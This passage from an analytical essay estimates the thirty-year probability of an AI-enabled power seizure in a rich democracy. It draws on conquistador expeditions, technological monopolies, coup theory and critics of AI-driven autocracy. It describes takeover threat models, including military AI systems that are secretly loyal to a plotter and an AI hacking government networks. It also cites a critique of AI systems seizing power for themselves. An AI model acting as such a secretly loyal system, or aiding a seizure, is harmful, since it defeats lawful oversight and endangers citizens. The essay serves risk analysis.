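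### Allies, guns and deference

Historians give some support to the idea that experience mattered. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) describes a typical expedition as 250 to 500 men with rarely more than twenty horses and few firearms. Most of the men had never been soldiers. They included artisans, notaries, merchants and farmers, and they fought at close quarters, where their metal weapons helped them most. Capturing the local ruler and governing through him had been the standard method since the conquest of the Canary Islands, so Cortés and Pizarro were following established practice when they took emperors hostage.

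The method depends on a ruler whom people will continue to obey. Kicza notes that conquering expeditions had little success against the desert, mountain and jungle peoples on the empire's frontiers. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions similarly said that political fragmentation made the Maya harder to conquer. The United States is partly centralized. It has one president and one chain of military command, but also courts, a legislature and fifty state governments that don't take orders from the president.

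Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* emphasises the people who fought on the Spanish side. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarises his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples with their own political aims. This fits the numbers at Tenochtitlan, where Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city and the two sides were roughly similar in size. It is therefore misleading to picture 500 men defeating millions. Cortés's achievement was to end up in control of a coalition that others had good reasons to join.

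Cortés won by recruiting tens of thousands of allies, which makes the conquistadors an awkward precedent for the routes to power Forethought describes, in which AI replaces the people whom plotters would otherwise have to persuade. He is a better precedent for a faction that uses AI to persuade, bargain and plan but still needs other people to fight for it.

Historians also disagree about how much European weapons contributed. Book Marks' *Empires of the Weak* outlines the economic historian Philip Hoffman's argument that Europe's pace of innovation came from a peculiar form of military competition. European rulers fought each other often and spent heavily on gunpowder weapons and armed ships, which they improved from one war to the next. If Hoffman is right, the conquests depended on a lead that had grown for generations and that rivals without the same competition found hard to close.

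In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) argues that the features of the military revolution were absent from European expeditions overseas. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference to powerful non-Western states. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, his later book, *Empires of the Weak*, argues more broadly that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. In this account, disease helped them in the Americas, and they came to control the seas largely by default, because Asia's great land powers took little interest in war and trade at sea.

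If Europeans had no general superiority, as Sharman argues, then overwhelming technology was clearly not necessary, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But if the Portuguese kept their ports because the large empires nearby didn't think them worth a war, then Afonso never conquered a large society, and only two of Kokotajlo's three precedents remain. Both were in the Americas, where disease was a factor. The thirty-year question also differs from the Portuguese case because it concerns a country's own government, which no state would be indifferent to losing.

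### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered the objection that he had picked his cases to suit his conclusion, but he thought three such conquerors from one small region in one generation could hardly be a coincidence. He also thought there had been few failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. He added that he had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that other cases would exist, and then found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. But a search for successful conquerors would find another one even if hundreds had failed, so finding Afonso doesn't show that failures were rare.

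When someone at the June talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. If so, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes in eight to fourteen attempts, a success rate of 14% to 25%.

Nobody seems to have made a complete list of these expeditions. The ten below are examples, and well-documented disasters are easier to find than small ones. A Macmillan history textbook describes the first four, and Kicza describes the fifth.

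| Place and date | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1521 | Juan Ponce de León | Calusa fighters fatally wounded him |
| Georgia coast, 1526 | Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Sickness and attacks soon ended the settlement |
| Gulf coast, 1528 | Pánfilo de Narváez | The expedition ended in shipwreck, and four men eventually reached Mexico |
| South-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Hernando de Soto | Over 600 men found no second Peru, and he died on the way |
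| Río de la Plata, 1536 | Pedro de Mendoza | Most of the men died of disease, hunger or attacks within a year |
| Southern Chile, 1550–53 | Pedro de Valdivia | The Mapuche killed him and later drove the Spanish from their southern towns |
| Zambezi valley, 1571–73 | Francisco Barreto | Disease killed him and most of his men |
| Morocco, 1578 | King Sebastian of Portugal | Moroccan forces killed him and destroyed his army |
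| Angola, 1589–90 | Luís Serrão | The kingdom of Ndongo and its allies defeated the Portuguese |
| Ceylon, 1594 | Pedro Lopes de Sousa | His local troops deserted, and the kingdom of Kandy destroyed the rest |

Adding these to Kokotajlo's three cases lowers the success rate from 3 in 3 to 3 in 13, or 23%. Even in a fair sample, three successes in three attempts would be weak evidence for a high rate, because they are statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 37%.

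Kokotajlo could fairly reply that most of the ten never attacked an empire. De Soto looked for one and didn't find it. If we count only attacks on established kingdoms, the failures are Morocco, Angola and Ceylon, and the success rate is 3 in 6. Sebastian's army in Morocco was also far larger than any that Cortés or Pizarro brought from Spain, and excluding it raises the rate to 3 in 5.

The list of successes is also incomplete. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada conquered the Muisca of present-day Colombia in the 1530s with fewer than 200 surviving men. At Plassey in 1757, the British East India Company's small army defeated the Bengal ruler's much larger army, whose commander had secretly agreed to change sides. Including both conquests gives 5 successes in 15 on the broad count and, for attacks on kingdoms, 5 in 8 with Sebastian or 5 in 7 without him. Depending on these choices, the success rate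 ranges from 23% to 71%, and a proper register could move it outside that range.

The failures also show that local allies were not enough for conquest, although they may have been necessary in Mexico and Peru. The Portuguese marched on Kandy with a princess they planned to install as queen, Sebastian invaded Morocco on behalf of a deposed sultan, and most of the army defeated in Angola was African. Someone who studied only Cortés and Pizarro might miss this and attribute conquest to local allies and a captive ruler. Knowing how Cortés fought was not enough either. Narváez had first-hand experience of the most successful conquistador's methods, because Cortés had beaten him in Mexico in 1520, but his own expedition ended in shipwreck in 1528.

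### Why the class gives no thirty-year figure

Answering the thirty-year question requires the chance that someone makes an attempt, as well as the success rate per attempt. Conquistadors made frequent attempts because private investors paid for them and the crown usually rewarded the winners. Nothing in this history indicates how often a small group with better AI than everyone else will try to seize the government of a rich democracy. If the chance of such an attempt within thirty years were 10%, the success rates above would give about a 2% to 7% chance of a successful seizure. If it were 1%, they would give 0.2% to 0.7%. The result depends mostly on the forecaster's guess about attempts, and the success rates come from societies with little resemblance to a modern state.

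These cases are better evidence about what is possible than about how likely it is. Cortés and Pizarro each started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' numbers and wealth and took the capital of an empire within a few years. They needed discontented groups willing to join them, a central ruler they could capture, and opponents who misjudged what they would do. Their success refutes the claim that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over. A forecaster who put the probability near zero for that reason should raise it, but these cases don't show by how much.

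## Estimating from how long technological monopolies last

The last candidate class, technological monopolies, is useful mainly for estimating how long a technological advantage lasts. Cortés needed two years to take Tenochtitlan, and the Aztecs could not start breeding horses or making steel in that time. The opponents of a group with superior AI might catch up much sooner than the Aztecs could have.

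The length of a monopoly matters because a group that stayed ahead long enough to turn better AI into force or wealth could take over the government before anyone else had the means to resist. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that a temporary lead can become permanent if the leader uses it to acquire things that keep their value, such as scarce minerals or sites for solar farms. They give the example of Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still owes much of its power to that land.

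### Nine past leads

The dates of the longer leads are approximate, because nobody can say exactly when an industry stopped being dominant.

| Lead | Dates | Length | What ended it | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British industry | 1780s–1880s | About a century | American and German industry caught up | A larger empire, but no control of rival great powers |
| German synthetic dyes | 1870s–1914 | About 40 years | War stopped exports, and enemy governments seized the patents | None |
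| Public electricity supply | 1882 | Under a year | London and New York both opened power stations that year | None |
| Jet aircraft (Germany) | 1939–41 | 21 months | Britain flew its own design | None |
| Nuclear weapons (United States) | 1945–49 | 4 years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb, with help from spies | None over the Soviet Union |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for making advanced chips (ASML) | From 2010 | At least 15 years | No commercial rival had appeared by 2025 | None; the Dutch government limits ASML's exports |
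| Standard Oil | About 1880–1911 | About 30 years | New competitors, then a court-ordered break-up | None |
| AT&T | 1913–84 | 71 years | An antitrust settlement | None |
| IBM mainframes | 1950s–80s | About 30 years | Smaller computers | None |

None of these leads gave a small group control of its own government. Parliament extended the vote three times during Britain's industrial century, and American courts and officials broke up both Standard Oil and AT&T. With zero seizures in nine leads, Laplace's rule gives a 9% chance of a seizure in the next one, but that figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Few of these leaders had anything that could defeat an army, and most show no sign of having wanted to.

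The table also mixes two kinds of duration. The nuclear monopoly's four years are how long one country alone had the bomb, while Britain's century is how long it stayed ahead overall as others copied one machine after another. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left for America in 1789 despite a ban on the emigration of skilled workers, and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The frame had been out of American reach for 21 years. A group planning to seize a government needs exclusive possession, because a slight lead is much less useful if the defenders have nearly the same tools.

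A monopoly on a technology takes time to exploit. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three months later. By the American military's judgement, the monopoly ended before the country had built an atomic force that could win a war.

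Four years may be longer than most exclusive leads last, since historians have little reason to name a monopoly that ended within months.

### Research on how technologies spread

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 45 years. Newer technologies had shorter lags, from more than a century on average for steamships to under twenty years for personal computers and the internet.

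These averages include the poorest countries, and the nearest rival usually catches up much sooner. They also measure only when a technology first arrives in a country. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now adopt new technologies almost as early as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. A rival could similarly match the leader's best AI model and still have far fewer chips to run it on.

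Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by training large numbers of engineers and adopting machine tools across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

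If Ding is right, a company with the best AI would not gain lasting economic power from that alone. But his evidence concerns national economies over several decades, and a plotter who only wants to break into a military command network doesn't need to transform an economy. Ding's findings are therefore evidence mainly against seizures that depend on wealth and industrial production.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some military innovations spread faster than others. High costs keep poor countries from adopting an innovation. Innovations that force a navy or army to reorganise are difficult even for rich countries, so the first to adopt them successfully keeps its advantage longer. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use them better, and few other countries have ever operated them effectively.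 The uses of AI that need little reorganisation are the quickest for a plotter to exploit, but also the quickest for rivals to adopt once they have comparable models.

### How far apart AI developers are in 2026

At the top, the gaps of a few months that Cotra describes have separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the last couple of years.

Chinese developers are further behind. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the lag at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI included private tests, which developers can't prepare a model for.

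The same difference appears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that they had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Hacking ability matters more than the average score to someone planning a seizure. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a UK government estimate that open models were four to seven months behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months as of October.

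A lag in months can mean how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, or how long the follower would need to reach the leader's. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index on 20 April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind in the first sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi and scored 159.4. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace Kimi's developers would need six to seven months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score. The margins of error are several points wide, so differences of a month or two mean little.

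A single score can also hide a longer lead in one area. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which covers 422 models from 59 organisations, found that developers have distinct patterns of strengths. A company only a month ahead overall might be much further ahead in the capabilities a seizure would require.

More seriously, all these comparisons rely mainly on models that developers have released. If a company kept its strongest system for its own use, its lead would be longer than any outside test could show. Anyone planning to seize power would have good reason to keep such a system private.

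### Will AI leads get longer?

Cotra warns that AI could accelerate AI research. The greater the speed-up, the larger the capability gap a short lead would represent. At today's pace, a four-month lead equals almost five points on Epoch's index. If progress were ten times as fast, it would equal about 47 points, more than the 33 points between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies on the same accelerating growth path, one of them one unit of time ahead. At time *t*, the follower's size is e^(t²) and the leader's is e^((t+1)²), so the leader is e^(2t+1) times as large. That is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and nearly 150 times at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

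In this example, the follower always reaches the leader's current size after one unit of time. Acceleration alone therefore makes a lead more powerful without making it last longer. For the lead to last longer, the leader must speed up more than its rivals. That could happen if it has more computing power for running AI researchers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). According to the same essay, AI will probably contribute more to research in the next few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

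Others might also have less time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much time other countries would have for a response if one country secretly broke an agreement to restrain AI development. In every variant that left them any time, they had less two years into the agreement than at the start.

However, leads in AI have so far been short despite very unequal resources. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion, but no durable lead in capability. Rivals can hire a leader's staff, work out its methods from published results, or train their own models on its models' answers (distillation).

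Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a rival that learns a method on the day of release still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Researchers and ideas also move in both directions, so the companies with the most computing power gain from copying too.

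Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Epoch roughly estimates that it lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. It also stops working if the leader withholds its best models. Theft would still work in that case. A trained model is a set of files, and someone who stole them could close the gap almost at once if they had enough chips to run the model. Spying is usually thought to have saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two, and the programme still had to produce its own plutonium.

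The gap between American and Chinese models may soon show how much followers depend on copying and on foreign chips. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, ranked third on one independent index, behind two American models. By November, American companies had made distillation harder, and a new US rule had restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship model is behind schedule, partly because of the measures against distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. A lag well beyond the previous maximum of 14 months would be good evidence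 that copying and rented chips had been keeping the gap small.

### Can a lead last long enough to use?

To find out whether a lead is long enough, a forecaster has to compare it with the conversion time, which is how long the leader needs to turn better AI into control of a government. Suppose that a lead has the same chance of ending in every month and lasts *L* months on average. The chance that it outlasts a conversion time of *C* months is then

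e^(−C/L).

The answer varies with the assumed conversion time. Breaking into government and military networks might take two months if the AI already had the skills. Some attacks are already quick and cheap to prepare. According to a report listed by Epoch AI, an open-weight model could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Designing new weapons and making a modest number of them might take a year.

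Building a robot army would take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock would pay for itself in under six months, so reinvesting the earnings could double the number of robots about every six months. At that rate, going from a thousand robots to a million would take ten doublings, or about five years. Outside investment could make this considerably faster.

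| Conversion time | Average lead of 3 months | Average lead of 7 months | Average lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 51% | 75% | 92% |
| 12 months | 2% | 18% | 61% |
| 60 months | Practically 0% | 0.02% | 8% |

Which column applies depends on whom the plotter has to stay ahead of. The head of an American AI company would face a government that could buy models from the company's closest competitors, so a three-month lead is a reasonable guess. A president who controlled every American developer might face opponents who had only open-weight models, so a lead of seven months is more appropriate. The last column assumes that AI research has greatly lengthened the lead.

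Assuming that a lead has a constant chance of ending is crude. The lag between American and Chinese models has never fallen below four months or risen above 14. If about 90% of leads fell within that range, with the rest split evenly above and below it, a lead would have an almost 100% chance of outlasting two months and about an 11% chance of outlasting twelve. It would still look likely to outlast the short conversion time and almost certain to end before the five-year one. AI could also shorten the conversion time itself, by designing weapons faster or running the factories that make them.

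Each percentage applies to one lead. If three separate leads of seven months on average arose while AI was strong enough to be dangerous, there would be a 45% chance that at least one outlasted a twelve-month conversion. Rivals could also act before the twelve months were up, as states do when they balance against a rising power.

To turn these figures into the probability of a seizure, a forecaster has to add several guesses that can't be drawn from the history of monopolies. Suppose there is an 80% chance that strong enough AI arrives within thirty years, a 5% chance that whoever leads at that point tries to seize the government, and a 50% chance that an attempt with enough time succeeds and lasts. With a seven-month average lead, the thirty-year probability of a seizure is 0.4% if conversion takes twelve months and 1.5% if it takes two. With the same leads but a 20% chance of an attempt,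 the probabilities are 1.4% and 6%.

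## Matching past cases to AI by causal mechanism

The six classes give answers to the thirty-year question that range from well below 1% to about two in three. Mechanism matching identifies what decided the outcome in each past case and gives the most weight to cases where the same causes would be at work in an AI-enabled power seizure. Venn reasoned this way in his example of an Englishman with consumption. Choosing the class that looks most like an AI-enabled power seizure doesn't narrow the range much, because each class resembles one in some respect.

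Five mechanisms explain most of the outcomes in the six classes: soldiers' expectations about who will win, rulers' dependence on helpers, the legal advantage of already holding office, a gap in capability, and resistance by rivals. Political scientists have the best-developed theories about the first two, which both involve people AI might replace.

### Why soldiers join a coup

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) examines coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and draws on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his argument that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up with the winners, so each backs the side he expects the others to back. The winner is therefore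 not always the side with more guns, which might win a battle, or the more popular side, which would win an election.

A simplified version of the officer's choice shows how much depends on expectations. Let *p* be the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, *a* his loss if he opposes a coup that succeeds, and *b* his loss if he joins one that fails. Joining is the safer choice when

p > b / (a + b).

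If failed plotters go to prison for life and officers who stayed loyal lose only their jobs when a coup succeeds, *b* might be four times *a*, and a commander joins only if he thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance of success. Each commander who joins raises the others' estimates of *p*, so an attempt that looked hopeless at first can become unstoppable within a day.

Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that plotters should seize the main broadcasters, shut down the rest and announce that they have already won. The same method also works against plotters. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients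 of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how Yeltsin's side convinced them that their troops would not obey, and they called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach accepts most of the theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too easily. In July 1944, the German officers plotting against Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. The plot collapsed once it was clear Hitler had survived, because both sides believed soldiers would never follow their generals against him while he lived. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In his On the Media interview soon after the attempt, Singh instead attributed the failure to the plotters leaving a channel on air and having a newsreader deliver an anonymous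 statement. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's own research, in which plotters in Ghana in 1967 successfully spread confusion but failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

These objections concern where expectations come from, and they fit the coup record well. American officers expect other American officers to obey the law, so *p* starts near zero and stays there, while it starts much higher in a country that has had five coups. So the same mechanism can produce both the high coup rate for all states and the very low rate for rich democracies. The answer to the thirty-year question depends on whether AI would change those expectations or make them irrelevant.

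Tom Davidson argued on AXRP that military AI could make officers' choices irrelevant even if a plotter controlled surprisingly little of it. If 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% were designed to stay out of a constitutional crisis, he thinks the 10% would be enough. A robot doesn't estimate *p* or fear prison. Its behaviour in a crisis depends on its training and instructions, so whoever controls those decides in advance what each officer used to decide for himself.

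### Why rulers need helpers

A plotter who wins over the army still needs people to help him govern, and those people can remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders from the dictator's circle, government or security forces removed 205 (68%). Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

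Even a popular uprising often needs help from inside the regime. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest. As protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and he was under arrest within three days. Svolik counts cases like this as popular uprisings, so the 68% may understate how much dictators depend on armed helpers.

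Boix and Svolik (2009) explain why dictators share power. No independent authority can hold a dictator to a bargain with his allies, so the bargain lasts only while they can credibly threaten to replace him. But rebellion is dangerous, so allies may tolerate a small breach. Svolik argues that a ruler who gets away with several can become what he calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer threaten. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century in this position. Such rulers are rare because allies usually still have the means to resist when a dictator tries to take more power.

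Forethought suggests that AI would let a new ruler replace even the loyal supporters who helped him take power. He would then become an established autocrat far sooner than Castro or Stalin did. The prospect of being replaced should also make supporters more reluctant to help him at the start. A general who expects to lose his place to a machine a year after the coup has less reason to join it, unless the plotter can already manage without him.

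Svolik's theory is about dictatorships, which lack the independent authority that courts have in a democracy. An American official who refuses an illegal order can hope that a court will protect him. A would-be autocrat in a democracy therefore has to overcome the courts as well as his helpers' doubts, which may be one reason so many leaders target the courts first.

### Which mechanisms operate in which class

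A sitting leader has a legal advantage because his orders look lawful and he can appoint the people who carry them out. This probably explains much of the difference in success rates between self-coups, most of which succeed, and ordinary coups, about half of which do. A capability gap lets one side do things that the other can't counter in time. Rivals are anyone able to organise against the attempt, including courts, opposition parties, competing companies and other states.

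| Class | What decided the outcome | What AI might change | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups in all states | Soldiers' expectations; helpers | Armed systems replace soldiers who would wait to see who is winning | Higher |
| Coups in rich democracies | Soldiers' expectation that the army will obey the law | Armed systems may follow one commander's orders even when they are illegal | Higher if such systems are in service, otherwise little change |
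| Elected leaders who dismantle checks | Legal advantage; helpers; resistance by courts and voters | AI replaces officials who would refuse, and improves both sides' strategy | Higher if the leader's AI is better than his opponents' |
| Hegemonic bids | Capability gap; resistance by other states | The gap may widen before an alliance can form | Higher abroad, with only an indirect effect at home |
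| Small conquering forces | Capability gap; local helpers; divided rivals | AI replaces local allies, or helps to recruit them | Higher if the gap is large |
| Technological monopolies | How long a capability gap lasts; copying by rivals | AI speeds up both the leader's research and the copying | Could go either way |

The plotter's dependence on helpers matters directly in four of the six classes, and in each of those AI would mainly help the plotter. These classes are not four independent pieces of evidence, because if AI turns out to be a poor substitute for people, the increase in estimated risk disappears from all four.

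The table also gives a reason to set aside the high rate for coups in all states. That rate comes largely from countries where officers had seen coups succeed and expected more coups, and AI would not give American officers that history.

### Carrying a finding over to a new case

The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a method for such comparisons, called comparative process tracing, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. To learn which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers trace the steps by which the poison causes cancer, then compare the species at the steps where they are most likely to differ. The mouse liver is much better than the rat liver at neutralising a dangerous by-product of the poison. The human liver is more like the rat's in this way, so the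 rat is the better guide. Researchers can skip many early steps, because a difference there matters only if it affects a later step.

A general, a president and the head of an AI company would try to seize power by different routes, but at a late step each would need armed units to either obey or stand aside. None could take unchecked control otherwise. A forecaster comparing past coups with the AI case should therefore focus most on who can command the armed forces, who can countermand an order, and what a unit does when two orders conflict.

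Steel also discussed a circularity in extrapolating from rats to humans, since one must already know a good deal about humans to know that rats are a good guide to them. Toxicologists can at least examine human liver cells. No country has yet replaced its soldiers with robots, so nobody can examine the part of the AI case that matters most.

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim give rules for when a result from one population holds in another. Their simplest formula, with the attempt itself taken as given, is

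P\*(y) = Σ P(y | z) P\*(z).

Here *y* is the outcome, a successful seizure, and *z* is a characteristic that affects the outcome and is more common in one setting than in the other. *P* describes past cases and *P*\* describes the new setting, so P(y | z) is the past success rate among attempts with characteristic *z*, and P\*(z) is the share of future attempts that will have it. Σ means adding the products for every value of *z*.

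Suppose *z* is the plotters' rank. Singh found that senior generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can control what other officers hear. With invented success rates of 70% for senior plotters and 30% for junior ones, and equal numbers of each, the past success rate is 50%. If nine in ten future plotters are senior, because only they can command the AI systems, and the success rate for each rank stays the same, the new overall rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%.

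That is valid only if the past rates for each rank still apply and past cases include every kind of future plotter. The second condition fails because no coup data set includes company heads. Suppose 60% of future plotters are senior officers or officials, 10% are junior and 30% run companies. At their past success rates, the first two groups contribute 45 percentage points to the overall success rate. Company heads could add anything from zero to 30, so the overall rate is between 45% and 75%, and further research on past coups would not narrow that range.

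### Can AI replace the helpers?

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought base their case on AI fully replacing the people a ruler would otherwise need. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the tasks that matter for seizing power and can control robots able to do a soldier's work. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back because people throughout society had stopped cooperating. He thinks a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace those people and stay in power. Three recent critics doubt that replacing them would be so easy.

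Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, presents an argument he made with the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*. Dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and capable ones, because a capable general is also best placed to stage a coup. AI offers dictators a way to monitor their subordinates better or do without them. But engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman emperors' guard, because they could delay a warning or hide a threat without anyone in the palace noticing.

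A simple calculation shows how unreliable engineers must be to cancel the ruler's gain from needing fewer people. Suppose he once needed 200 key people, each with a 1% chance of betraying him, and any single betrayal would bring him down. He survives with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If he needs only twenty engineers, each with the same 1% chance, he survives with probability 82%. If each engineer is ten times as likely to betray him, because nobody can detect it, that falls to 12%. The praetorian argument therefore holds only if engineers are much less reliable than generals. Rulers who see the danger will pay engineers well to keep them loyal. Russia already gives its IT workers draft deferments and subsidised mortgages.

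Gunitsky limits his argument to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects AI systems to run themselves soon. The engineers may not remain indispensable for thirty years. His evidence about the transition seems stronger to me than his evidence about the end state, if only because some of the transition has already happened.

A Chinese monitoring system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it tracked. People can obstruct a leader's plan to replace them while the leader still needs them.

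Gunitsky also points out that most autocracies will have to rent their AI from abroad. That dependence protects other countries more than the United States, because the leading developers are American companies and a US president has more power over them than a Gulf monarch has. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month.

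*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a "calibration dilemma" in automated repression. A system that predicts who is dangerous will punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash if its threshold is low, but will miss real opponents if its threshold is high. In an invented city of ten million with 1,000 serious organisers, a system that catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would pick out 990 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter setting that wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 might accuse about 1,000 innocent people but catch only 600 organisers.

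Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering won't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials manipulate the figures. They describe Chinese policy as swinging between tightening and abrupt loosening, as when the "zero covid" restrictions ended in December 2022, shortly after nationwide protests. Those restrictions were much more than an AI system, though, and the Communist Party stayed in power. The dilemma also matters less for the seizure itself than for keeping control for years afterwards. During the seizure, a plotter mainly has to deal with judges, legislators and commanders whose names are public, so he doesn't need prediction to find them.

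*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is about AI systems seizing power for themselves, but many of the obstacles it describes would also face a human plotter. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is generally locked up and has no internet connection. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says hackers could have disabled virtually none of it. The military also changes slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

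This is good evidence that a company head who tried to hack his way to power in the next few years would fail. It is weaker evidence that a president would fail, because a president can give orders to the people operating the equipment. Steckler himself lists one possible route as persuading or threatening leaders into ordering the military to stand down, and Singh's theory suggests that a plotter may need no more than that. A thirty-year delay like the cavalry's would also last the whole period the question covers, but a shorter one would leave time for an attempt.

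Together, the critics' arguments suggest that full replacement would be slow and could be obstructed, but they don't show that it is impossible. Partial replacement might be enough for a plotter who already holds office.

### The thirty-year question as a chain

A seizure succeeds only if someone attempts it, enough of the armed forces obey or stand aside, resistance fails, and control lasts. The probability of each step must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The table gives one set of values for a future in which most of the helpers a seizure needs in the government and armed forces are still human, and another for a future in which AI has replaced most of them.

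| Link | Most helpers are human | AI replaces most helpers | Most relevant past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes an attempt | 10% | 20% | Self-coup attempts and democratic declines in rich countries |
| Enough force is loyal or stands aside | 50% | 80% | Coups; technological monopolies for company heads |
| Resistance fails | 50% | 80% | Elected leaders who dismantled checks; hegemonic bids for how rivals combine |
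| Control lasts | 50% | 80% | Recoveries from breakdown; removals of dictators |
| All four | 1.25% | 10% | |

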